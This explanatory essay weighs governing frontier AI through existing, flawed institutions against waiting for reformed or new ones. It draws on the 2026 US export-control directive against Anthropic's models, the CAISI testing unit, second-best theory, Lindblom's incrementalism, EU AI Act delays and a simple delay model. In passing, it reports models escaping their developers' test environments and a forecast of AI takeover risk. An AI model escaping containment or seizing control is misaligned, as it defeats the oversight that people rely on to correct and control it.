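# Governing AI through existing institutions, flaws included, or waiting for better ones

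## What counts as an existing, a reformed and a new institution

AI governance is the set of laws, agencies, courts and company rules that a society uses to control how developers build and release AI systems. Much of the current debate concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability of their time. A government worried about these models has two broad options. It can act at once, using powers and institutions that predate the technology and have well-known faults, or it can first reform those institutions or build better ones while developers keep working.

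The United States, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, used existing institutions to govern AI in June 2026. Congress had given no agency explicit authority over the release of AI models, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, to order the developer Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers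 late that day, Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

An old law had thus achieved in one evening something that no AI statute provided for. Whether that counts in favour of old institutions depends on what "institution" means.

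An existing institution is a legislature, agency, court or body of law that already operates and was not created for AI. Examples are Congress, the Commerce Department and company law, which determines whose interests directors must serve. A reformed institution is an existing one whose powers, procedures or staffing have been changed to fix a known defect, such as a court that gains judges to clear its backlog. A new name or a new minister does not count as reform. A new institution is a body with its own mandate and staff, created for AI. The term "existing authority" is narrower than "existing institution" and means a legal power that officials can already apply to AI without a new statute.

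### Power, body and competence

People who talk about "using existing institutions" tend to conflate a legal power, the body that holds it, and that body's competence, meaning whether it has the people, tools and knowledge to use the power well.

In June the Commerce Department had all three but failed to bring them together. It had the power, and its standards agency, NIST, housed a small unit that tests frontier models, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The newsletter article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from Transformer, credits the unit with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline. Yet by Transformer's account, which rests partly on unnamed sources, the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the test results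 had little influence on it. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the unit.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has statutory authority, the power to recall products and decades of practice. Voluntary commitments by AI companies have none of these. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares several governance regimes and finds that the FDA shows the least strain from new technology. The paper also warns that at some level of AI capability, even a well-designed institution may no longer be able to keep up.

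*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades national AI policies using separate criteria for a body's mandate, its independence and legal authority, and its resources and expertise. It ranks a policy that gives a named body a defined task above one that relies on existing bodies without clearly expanding their mandate or resources.

Most arguments for existing institutions are about power. In *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2024), two analysts from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued that agencies could start immediately, and that it is easier to teach sector experts how AI works than to teach AI experts every sector. They also granted that many agencies would need more technical staff and new testing procedures. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calls existing government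 institutions poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier models. So there is little dispute about competence, and the disagreement is over whether an agency that lacks it should begin anyway.

### The jobs to be done

Governing frontier models involves at least five jobs:

- getting information from developers about what they are training, what it can do and what has gone wrong;
- testing models for dangerous capabilities and for failures of control;
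- stopping a release or a training run;
- compensating people whom an AI system has harmed;
- steering the decisions that companies make internally, such as how much risk to accept and when to hold a model back.

An institution may do one of these tasks well and be useless for another. A court can award damages, but normally only after harm has happened, and judges have no staff who could test a model. Testers can find a danger but have no power to act on it. The export-control directive stopped the use of two finished models within hours, but a training run is a different target because there is no product to withdraw yet.

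The government can sometimes stop a broad release without a formal order. On 26 June, two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress attributes OpenAI's decision to an implicit threat. That is an inference about OpenAI's motives, but the timing makes it reasonable.

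The White House has so far relied on promises for testing and for steering inside companies. In September six developers signed its Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball describes it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. Under dates set later, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a compliance review by an independent board committee by the end of January. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

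### Weak institutions and misdirected ones

A "flawed" institution can be weak or misdirected, and the two conditions call for different remedies. Slowness and lack of expertise make an institution weak, so that it does the right thing too seldom and too late. A town's food inspectorate is weak if it has one inspector for six hundred kitchens. Capture by industry, favouritism and retaliation make an institution misdirected, so that it works against its own purpose. The inspectorate is misdirected if the inspector warns the mayor's friends before a visit and closes the restaurant of a man who criticised the mayor. Hiring a second inspector would improve the weak inspectorate, but in the misdirected one it would help the mayor protect more friends and punish more critics.

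Congress is an existing institution. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The charge of misdirection is mainly against the executive branch. Since February the Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic in court over whether it may designate the company a "supply chain risk", and the Center for American Progress interprets the export controls in light of that dispute. It gives hypothetical examples of what secret control over releases would allow. One party's national committee could get early access to a new model before an election while the other's got none, or a company in which the president's family has invested could win approval while its rival was refused. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate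 and that another administration might have done much the same.

The government has not made the directive public, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so outsiders cannot tell whether it protects national security or punishes a company. This makes the distinction hard to apply in practice. Anyone can count a backlog, but misdirection usually comes to light only if somebody can see the reasons for a decision and take them to a judge. Anthropic has asked for the power to block unsafe models to rest on a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

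The two conditions also reinforce each other. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI. Transformer reports that antipathy toward Anthropic was part of the reason. If so, favouritism in the White House weakened CAISI.

### Two hard cases

CAISI does not fit the definitions neatly because it is a new unit inside an old department. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, at President Biden's direction, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It has since been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It counts as a new institution because it exists only for AI and has its own staff.

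The tasks on NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations and guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, but CAISSI has no listed power to compel anyone. No statute fixes these tasks. CAISSI has about $15 million for the year, a third of it from a loan, while the UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much. By November CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

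The *AI Regulatory Options Memo* (2023) from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, argues that a new office inside an existing agency avoids the cost and delay of founding a new agency and can draw on its host's powers and competence. CAISI did start quickly, but it did not gain its host's powers. When its host used them in June, CAISI had only a marginal role in the decision. It is best classed as a new institution that has its own structure and expertise but depends on an existing one for everything else, including protection from political pressure. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, arguing that the Commerce Department's mission of economic growth can conflict with safety.

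The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government codes, is the reverse case, an old agency with a new AI mandate. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told it to develop, with other agencies, a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. It must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", open to government review before release. The NSA still counts as an existing institution rather than a reformed one, because it has been given more work but nobody has changed it to fix a defect.

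The NSA brings its habit of secrecy to this work. One article in Just Security warns that under the order the NSA can designate models by a secret procedure, and that the government and a developer might then keep a model among a few "trusted partners" indefinitely. Secrecy serves a code-breaking agency well, but it is much harder to defend in a body that helps decide which models the public may use. Another writer in Just Security thinks the benchmarking is worthwhile and that the scheme's main flaw is being voluntary, since it cannot bind a developer who would rather not take part.

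Old bodies with new AI mandates are also common outside the United States. They make up four in five of the institutions covered in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

### From use to replacement

The choice is therefore a range, and a government can stand at different points on it for different jobs.

At one end of the range, governing AI through existing institutions means using an institution as it stands. American law makes the Federal Aviation Administration responsible for minimum safety standards for aircraft, engines and on-board appliances, whether or not they contain AI. CSET's *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, the report on which the Council on Foreign Relations article is based, recommends this approach as the most effective in the near term.

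A government can also stretch a power to cover something its drafters did not foresee. Two years before the June directive, LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* listed the export regulations among the most promising candidates, alongside the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The memo also concluded that a robust oversight regime would almost certainly require new legislation. Powers stretched in this way tend to be poorly suited to their new use. The directive, for example, was aimed at foreigners, and Americans lost access to the two models only because Anthropic saw no other way to comply.

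A government can go further and add to an institution by giving it a statutory duty, a larger budget, technical staff or a new office. Depending on what the government adds, the result is a reformed institution or a new one inside an old one.

The most extensive change is to found a separate body that replaces the existing institution or takes over the job. According to an options sheet by SCSP (2023), a standalone agency would gather expertise in one place, adapt faster and catch problems that fall between departments. It would also be costly and slow to establish, might struggle to recruit, and could draw regulation away from the agencies that know each sector. The new body does not have to be a government agency. The Cato Institute points to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry largely polices its own brokers.

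In December 2026 the United States is relying on existing institutions, and stretching them, while Congress debates what to add. AI capabilities are rising fast. In April Anthropic announced a model with breakthrough hacking abilities, by August the Cato Institute was writing about models that had escaped their developers' test environments, and in early December the NSA urged immediate upgrades to cryptographic standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covers, as Conner (2026) observed in *The Many Open Questions*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills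 yet* that several bills are pending, three of which would place a new regulator inside the Commerce Department. They rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If the new Congress passed the bill on its first day in January 2027, those measures would begin to apply in mid-2028.

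## The argument for using flawed institutions, premise by premise

The argument for governing AI through existing institutions, flaws included, has five premises:

1. Decisions that matter will fall due before better institutions are ready.
2. Existing institutions can reach the conduct that matters.
3. Used with their flaws, they do more good than harm.
4. Under strain, tested institutions hold better than improvised ones.
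5. Using them does not prevent better ones.

The conclusion is that governments should use the institutions they have for decisions that cannot wait, and build better ones in the meantime.

Jack Corrigan and Owen Daniels, two CSET analysts, make a large part of this argument in the Council on Foreign Relations article. They stress speed and the breadth of the powers that agencies already hold, and claim these benefits "at least in the short term". They also want agencies to ask for specific new powers where they find gaps. They say much less about the harm a flawed agency might do.

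Using existing institutions as a stopgap is different from believing that existing law will always be enough, though the two views are easy to confuse. If a competent AI regulator opened tomorrow, supporters of the stopgap would hand the work over to it, while people who think existing law is enough would ask why it was needed. The permanent view also requires a stronger claim, that existing powers will cover whatever AI systems do in ten years as well as the decisions due now.

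The premise about timing rules out only well-built new institutions, which would arrive too late. A government could still hastily set up a new body in a month, so the argument also needs the premise about strain.

### Decisions will fall due before better institutions are ready

In 2024, Corrigan and Daniels did not expect Congress to pass comprehensive AI legislation before 2025. Congress still has not passed any, so they have been right about the timing so far.

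The premise would be false if people could set up a better institution before the important decisions had to be made, or could postpone those decisions until it was ready. A pause in AI development would postpone them, but unless developers paused voluntarily, only an existing institution could order a pause this year.

A more serious objection is that the later work on a new institution starts, the later it will be ready. If Congress had passed a law with the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay in mid-2024, its measures would have applied from the beginning of 2026, months before the Commerce Department's June directive. "There is no time to build" can be true every year because people believed it the year before and didn't start. The premise supports using existing institutions for decisions in 2027, but it isn't a reason to delay building new ones for decisions in 2029.

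### Existing institutions can reach the conduct that matters

Corrigan and Daniels treat AI systems as tools, and point out that most of the places where people will use them already have a regulator. That works well for cockpit software. But developers train frontier models before anyone has settled what they are for, and an aviation or medicines regulator has no obvious authority over the training run, the security of the finished model or its use inside the company. The premise is false wherever the dangerous conduct falls outside every existing regulator's powers. Corrigan and Daniels concede that some AI applications probably do fall outside those powers and may need new statutes.

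Judges can also narrow an agency's reach. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Corrigan and Daniels think this may even be a reason to use existing powers, since an agency that does so avoids putting scarce resources into new procedures that might then face a legal challenge. That is plausible when an agency stays close to what Congress had in mind, but much less so when it stretches an old power, because it then depends on deference that courts no longer owe it.

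Reach can also fall short when many bodies each cover only part of AI governance. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that some international functions may need entirely new institutions, but that governments will more often have to extend the mandates of existing ones. It predicts a patchwork with nobody in charge, and warns of gaps, duplicated work and "forum shopping", in which a dissatisfied government turns to whichever body suits it. Domestic agencies can leave similar gaps if each assumes that another is handling a problem.

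### They do more good than harm

Whether an institution does more good than harm depends on what it is compared with. For a decision due next month, no ideal regulator is available, so the alternative to a flawed institution is usually that the developer decides or nobody does.

The best-known defence of this way of comparing comes from the economist Amartya Sen. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2009) objected to theories of justice, above all John Rawls's, that start by describing perfectly just institutions. He argued that such a description is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for choosing among the options a society really has. In his example, knowing that the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world doesn't help someone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí.

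The option that most resembles the ideal is not necessarily the best one. Sen illustrates this with wine: a person who prefers red to white may like either better than a mixture of the two, although the mixture is closer to red than white wine is. The Commerce Department's testing unit, with its AI mandate and technical staff, looks far more like an ideal AI regulator than an export-control office does. But on 12 June the government could use its export-control powers, but not the testing unit, to stop a model.

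Sen also doubts that impartial people would agree on the ideal. He imagines three children quarrelling over a flute. Only the first can play it, the second has no other toys, and the third made it. Each has a serious claim, and different theories of justice favour different children. People who want a licensing agency for AI and people who would leave it to courts and insurers may never agree on the best regime either, but they could still agree that an order with published reasons is better than a secret one.

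Sen borrows a distinction from Indian jurisprudence between *niti*, the correctness of rules and organisations, and *nyaya*, what actually happens to people under them. Debates about new institutions often judge the proposed institution by *niti* and the existing one by *nyaya*. A proposed agency has only a charter, so its supporters compare what it is meant to do with what the Commerce Department has done. A fairer comparison would assume that the new agency would also face vacancies, lawsuits and pressure from the White House. It would also give the Commerce Department no credit for powers that it holds on paper but uses badly.

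How flawed an institution can be and still be worth using depends on how much good its justified decisions do compared with the harm its bad ones do. Suppose a department can halt the release of a model, and a fraction *p* of its halts are justified. Each justified halt does an amount of good *B*, and each mistaken or abusive one does an amount of harm *H*. The power does more good than harm when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or when *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). If *B* and *H* are equal, more than half of the halts must be justified. If *B* is nine times *H*, more than one in ten must be. This is one reason people who fear a catastrophe tend to be more willing to accept clumsy regulators than people who think the danger is modest.

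The sum suits a weak institution, whose mistakes are more or less random. It works less well for a misdirected institution, which may leave a friendly company's dangerous model alone, lowering *p*, and may teach every other company that criticism will be punished, raising *H*. The premise is most likely to fail in this case, and this is the strongest objection to the whole argument. It is impossible to tell from the June directive whether the premise has failed while the reasons for the directive remain secret.

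### The theorem of the second best

Even an honest institution can do harm by doing its own job properly. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave the general reason in their 1956 theorem of the second best.

An economy at its optimum satisfies several conditions, such as every price equaling the full cost of producing one more unit. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that when one of these conditions cannot be met, satisfying as many of the others as possible need not help, because the best outcome still available will generally depart from them too. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, Lipsey (2012) restates the result by saying that the effect of any one policy change on welfare depends on its context.

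The textbook case is a monopolist that pollutes. A monopolist makes too little of its product, to keep the price up, while a polluter makes too much because other people bear part of the cost. The course notes *Monopoly + Negative Externalities*, which draw on a 1969 paper by the economist James Buchanan, give a numerical example. Buyers will pay 100 − *Q* dollars for unit number *Q*, which costs the firm 10 + *Q* dollars to make and does $30 of damage to the neighbours.

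Society gains from another unit as long as buyers value it at more than the production cost plus the damage. The gain ends where 100 − *Q* = 10 + *Q* + 30, so the ideal output is 30 units. The monopolist ignores the damage, but it has to cut its price on every unit to sell one more, so an extra unit brings in only 100 − 2*Q*. It stops where 100 − 2*Q* = 10 + *Q*, which is also 30 units, so the two faults cancel exactly.

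Now let a government correct one fault at a time:

- **It breaks up the monopoly and ignores the pollution.** Competing firms expand until the price equals their own cost, at 100 − *Q* = 10 + *Q*, or 45 units. The last 15 units do more harm than good, and society loses $225.
- **It taxes the pollution at $30 a unit and leaves the monopoly.** The firm now stops where 100 − 2*Q* = 40 + *Q*, at 20 units. Society goes without 10 units that were worth making and loses $100.
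- **It does both.** Output returns to 30 units and nothing is lost.

Either correction alone is worse than leaving both faults in place. This is not true at every level of pollution, however. The same equations give these losses, in dollars, when the damage is lighter or heavier and the tax always equals the damage:

| Policy | Damage of $10 a unit | Damage of $30 a unit | Damage of $60 a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
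| Leave both faults | 100 | 0 | 225 |
| Break up the monopoly only | 25 | 225 | 900 |
| Tax the pollution only | 178 | 100 | 25 |
| Do both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When pollution is light, breaking up the monopoly is a clear improvement and the tax does harm, but the reverse is true when pollution is heavy.

Institutions can also have faults that offset each other. If an agency is biased against certain companies, its slowness limits the damage the bias can do. Doubling its speed without correcting the bias could make things worse, as breaking up the polluting monopoly could. Strict enforcement of a single old law can backfire in the same way. If no safety law keeps developers from racing each other, an antitrust authority that forbids them to agree on a slower pace may remove the only limit on the race.

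The theorem challenges both reformers and defenders of existing institutions, because neither fixing one defect nor applying an existing law more faithfully is certain to improve outcomes. A flaw also does not prove that an institution does harm, since another flaw may be offsetting it.

Scholars disagree about how far the theorem can guide a government. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the mathematics from its economic setting and extends it to the choice of normative principles, which supports using it outside markets. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* dismisses its use in policy analysis as "filling imaginary economic boxes". The monopoly example does work only because somebody has written down the curves, which nobody has done for the Commerce Department. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when the full optimum and the true second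 best are both unattainable, meeting the ideal conditions one by one is the best policy in quite general circumstances. Lipsey rejects this. If Ng were right, a government could fix whichever flaw it found first. On Lipsey's view, it must first ask what harm that flaw has been limiting, which seems safer with institutions. Before Congress speeds up an agency, for instance, it could look at which companies the agency has been pursuing.

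### Tested institutions hold better under strain

An old agency has procedures its staff know and court rulings that mark the limits of its powers, and companies know where to appeal. A body that a government improvises in an emergency has to settle all this while making its first decisions.

Events in 2026 give this some support. The new testing unit lost its leader within days, while the older department that housed it could issue a binding order in one evening. But acting quickly under strain is different from deciding well, and the unit's tests seem to have had little influence.

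The premise would be false if old institutions' experience did not carry over to the new kind of strain. An agency that has survived for sixty years has shown that it can cope with the problems of those years. The Council on Foreign Relations article uses the Federal Aviation Administration as its model agency, but mentions that it has come under fire after safety mishaps at companies it oversees. Decades of practice did not prevent trouble with aircraft, so they do not guarantee success with AI. Age may also make an institution better at resisting change, including change it needs. The premise is therefore more convincing when the emergency calls for something the institution already does, such as stopping an export, than when the task is new.

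### Using them does not prevent better ones

Corrigan and Daniels expect flawed institutions to improve through use. An agency that lists its powers and tries to apply them to AI finds out which powers it lacks, and can then ask Congress for those. The Department of Health and Human Services had made such a list by 2024. The premise would be false if the stopgap took away the pressure for reform, or gave officials and companies a stake in keeping it in place.

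The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended a similar way of working in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959). In what he called the "root" method, officials first settle their values and then analyse the alternative policies comprehensively. In the "branch" method, they choose goals and means together and compare only a few policies that differ slightly from the current one. The Texas Politics Project's *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* explains that officials using the branch method judge a policy partly by the support it can win. Lindblom thought that officials with limited time and knowledge had to work this way. Bendor's *Incrementalism* (2015) concludes that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning has stood up well. His full alternative has almost disappeared as a strategy, though its main elements are thriving in many fields.

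Officials who use the branch method neglect important alternatives, a drawback that the University of Utah's *Muddling Through* includes in its outline of the two methods. Political philosophers make the same complaint about Sen, often by comparing reform to climbing. As Gaus (2018) describes the idea, a climber who only steps uphill will reach the top of the hill he started on, which may be low, and he may have to go down first to reach a higher peak. *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) raises the hardest version, in which a society can become more just in the long run only by sacrificing one generation for those that follow. The essay argues that comparing options well in such cases still requires a theory of the ideal.

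In AI governance, a well-run system of secret orders might be better than any slight variation on it but worse than an open, statutory system. The Commerce Department could get a little better each year at testing models and drafting directives, and the companies could get better at negotiating with it. Moving to the open system would mean a year or two of lawsuits and duplicated reviews, with worse control over releases in the meantime. Officials who considered only small changes would therefore never make the move.

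The philosopher Gerald Gaus nevertheless thought Sen more right than wrong. Going downhill means accepting certain losses for uncertain gains, and the less a proposed society resembles any that people have tried, the less anyone knows about how it would work. Will Wilkinson sets out this reasoning in the Niskanen Center's *How political idealism leads us astray* (2016). He notes that revolutionary communists fought the reforms that produced European social democracy because the reforms worked and they feared contented workers would settle for them. Anyone who rejects existing institutions purely for fear of entrenching them has a milder form of the same problem, because they too must turn down real improvements today.

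*Pursuing social progress* (Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens, 2026) uses a computer simulation to estimate roughly how often a climber gets stuck and how far short of the ideal it finishes. Each square of a 33-by-33 grid represents a possible society, and its height represents how good that society is. "Problem-solvers" always move to the best adjacent square and stop when none is better. "Ideal-seekers" know where the best square on the grid is, look at the three neighbouring squares closest to it and move to the best of those. On open ground, every ideal-seeker reached the ideal, compared with 35% of problem-solvers, and problem-solvers finished on average at 73% of the ideal's value. The trade-off was that about one in six of the ideal-seekers' steps took them to a worse square.

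The researchers then removed some of the squares to represent arrangements that nobody could achieve in practice. After this change, 67% of ideal-seekers and 31% of problem-solvers reached the ideal. The ideal-seekers who failed stopped at 37% of the ideal's value on average, compared with 56% for the problem-solvers who failed. About 6% of all ideal-seekers ended up lower than they had started, which by design cannot happen to a problem-solver. When roughly a third of the squares were removed, only 39% of ideal-seekers reached the ideal.

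These figures support the worry about low hills, since most problem-solvers do get stuck on one. But Hankins and colleagues call their basic model extremely generous to the ideal-seekers, who know exactly where the ideal is and never see it move. Nobody designing an AI regulator has that advantage. The simulation also has no deadlines, so an agent that goes downhill can take as many steps as it needs to climb again. A government that dismantles a working agency to build a better one may have to deal with a dangerous AI model while it has neither.

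## What waiting costs

Decisions about AI may be needed before better institutions are ready, depending on how fast the technology and governments move. Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that AI makes this problem worse because even a model's developers may not know at first what it can do.

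A law can also come too early. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million.

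The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a society can change a technology cheaply while it is young, but doesn't yet know which changes it will want. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a town council in 1905 could have kept cars out of the centre with a by-law, but its members had no experience of traffic jams. By 1965 the council understood the problem, but the town had already built a ring road, car parks and a shopping centre that people couldn't reach on foot.

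AI is already becoming hard to change in this way. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Many customers, investors and employees therefore stand to lose from a rule that alters the product. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, since better forecasting was unlikely to solve the problem.

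### How fast AI is moving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's "time horizon" as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, and a doubling about every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time as seven months.

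The doubling time changes little under reanalysis. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler varied the assumptions about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time always moved by less than 10%. The horizons are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth was therefore easier to achieve than it looked, but the best models now handle tasks much longer than 30 minutes.

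A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

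The 3.6-month figure therefore probably overstates how fast models are improving at work in general. It may be about right for hacking, because an attack either works or fails and a computer can check the result.

Forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, differ by more than twenty years. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Earlier in 2026 he had said three to five. His co-founder Shane Legg gives "minimal AGI" a 65% chance before 2028, Digg reported in November. The same month Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. A panel of experts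 and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave 2050 as its median date for AGI, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

These forecasts cover more than one event. Christiano's was about a disaster, which might come before or after anything worth calling AGI. The panel set a demanding standard, requiring AI to beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the human cost. "Minimal AGI" is presumably a lower standard.

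Recent track records favour the shorter forecasts. Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-made solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd suggests that whatever company leaders predict for the next six months will take between six and 18 months. Applying that ratio to longer forecasts goes beyond his evidence, but it would turn Hassabis's two to three years into two to nine years.

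### How fast the European Union moved

The EU AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to write a new law for AI. Its most demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The European Commission proposed postponing these duties in November 2025, nine months before most of them were due to start.

| Date | Event | Years since proposal |
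|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| June 2024 | EU adopts it | 3.1 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 3.3 |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start for stand-alone high-risk systems | 5.3 |
| 2 December 2027 | New start for stand-alone high-risk systems | 6.6 |
| 2 August 2028 | New start for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 7.3 |

The postponement was part of the Digital Omnibus, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for stand-alone systems. A timeline from SAIG shows a one-year extension for AI inside products such as medical devices and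 lifts.

One reason for the delay, according to the law firm Cobalt, was that technical standards, the Commission's guidelines and the system for checking that products comply were all unfinished. Europe had the statute two years before the original deadline, but companies still lacked what they needed to obey it. An institution's lead time, from the decision to create it until it works competently, can therefore run well past the date a law enters into force.

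If METR's figure is right, the task length that models can handle will double more than four times during the 16-month postponement alone. If Naam is right that progress in real work is much slower, the mismatch is smaller but still large. Even one doubling a year would mean six between the proposal and the new start date.

But the EU moved faster on frontier models than the high-risk duties suggest. While negotiating the Act, legislators added duties for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT made such models a public concern, and the Omnibus did not change their dates. Three years is therefore a better guess than seven for how long a determined government needs.

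### A model of delay

A simple model can show what a wait of three years would cost. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are assumptions.

Suppose that AI creates a risk of *h* a year, and that this lasts for *H* years. Existing institutions remove a share *e* of the risk. Better institutions would remove a larger share *r*, but only from year *T* onwards. Let *e* be 0.2, *r* be 0.6, *H* be six years and *T* be three. With no institutions at all, society's total exposure would be 6*h*. A government has three strategies:

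- **Existing institutions alone.** They remove a fifth of the risk for six years, which leaves 0.8 × 6 = 4.8*h*.
- **Waiting for better ones.** Society bears the full risk for three years and 40% of it for the next three, or 3 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2*h*.
- **Using the old until the new arrive.** Exposure is 0.8 × 3 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6*h*.

Relying only on existing institutions removes *ehH* in total, while waiting for better ones removes *rh*(*H* − *T*). Existing institutions remove more only if *T*/*H* is greater than 1 − *e*/*r*, which is two thirds here. Relying on them alone therefore makes sense only if better institutions would take more than four of the six years to arrive.

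Using both beats waiting by *ehT*, or 0.6*h*, if the stopgap does not delay its replacement. Each year of delay reduces this gain by (*r* − *e*)*h*, because society has the weaker protection for that year instead of the stronger. The gain disappears once the delay reaches *eT*/(*r* − *e*), or 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 years. Earlier stopgaps give some idea of how likely such a delay is.

The results change if better institutions arrive after the danger has passed or done its damage (*T* > *H*). Waiting then leaves the whole 6*h*, and existing institutions, however poor, are the only protection. This is roughly the position of anyone who accepts Hassabis's forecast, treats AGI as the end of the period and thinks a good regulator takes three years to build.

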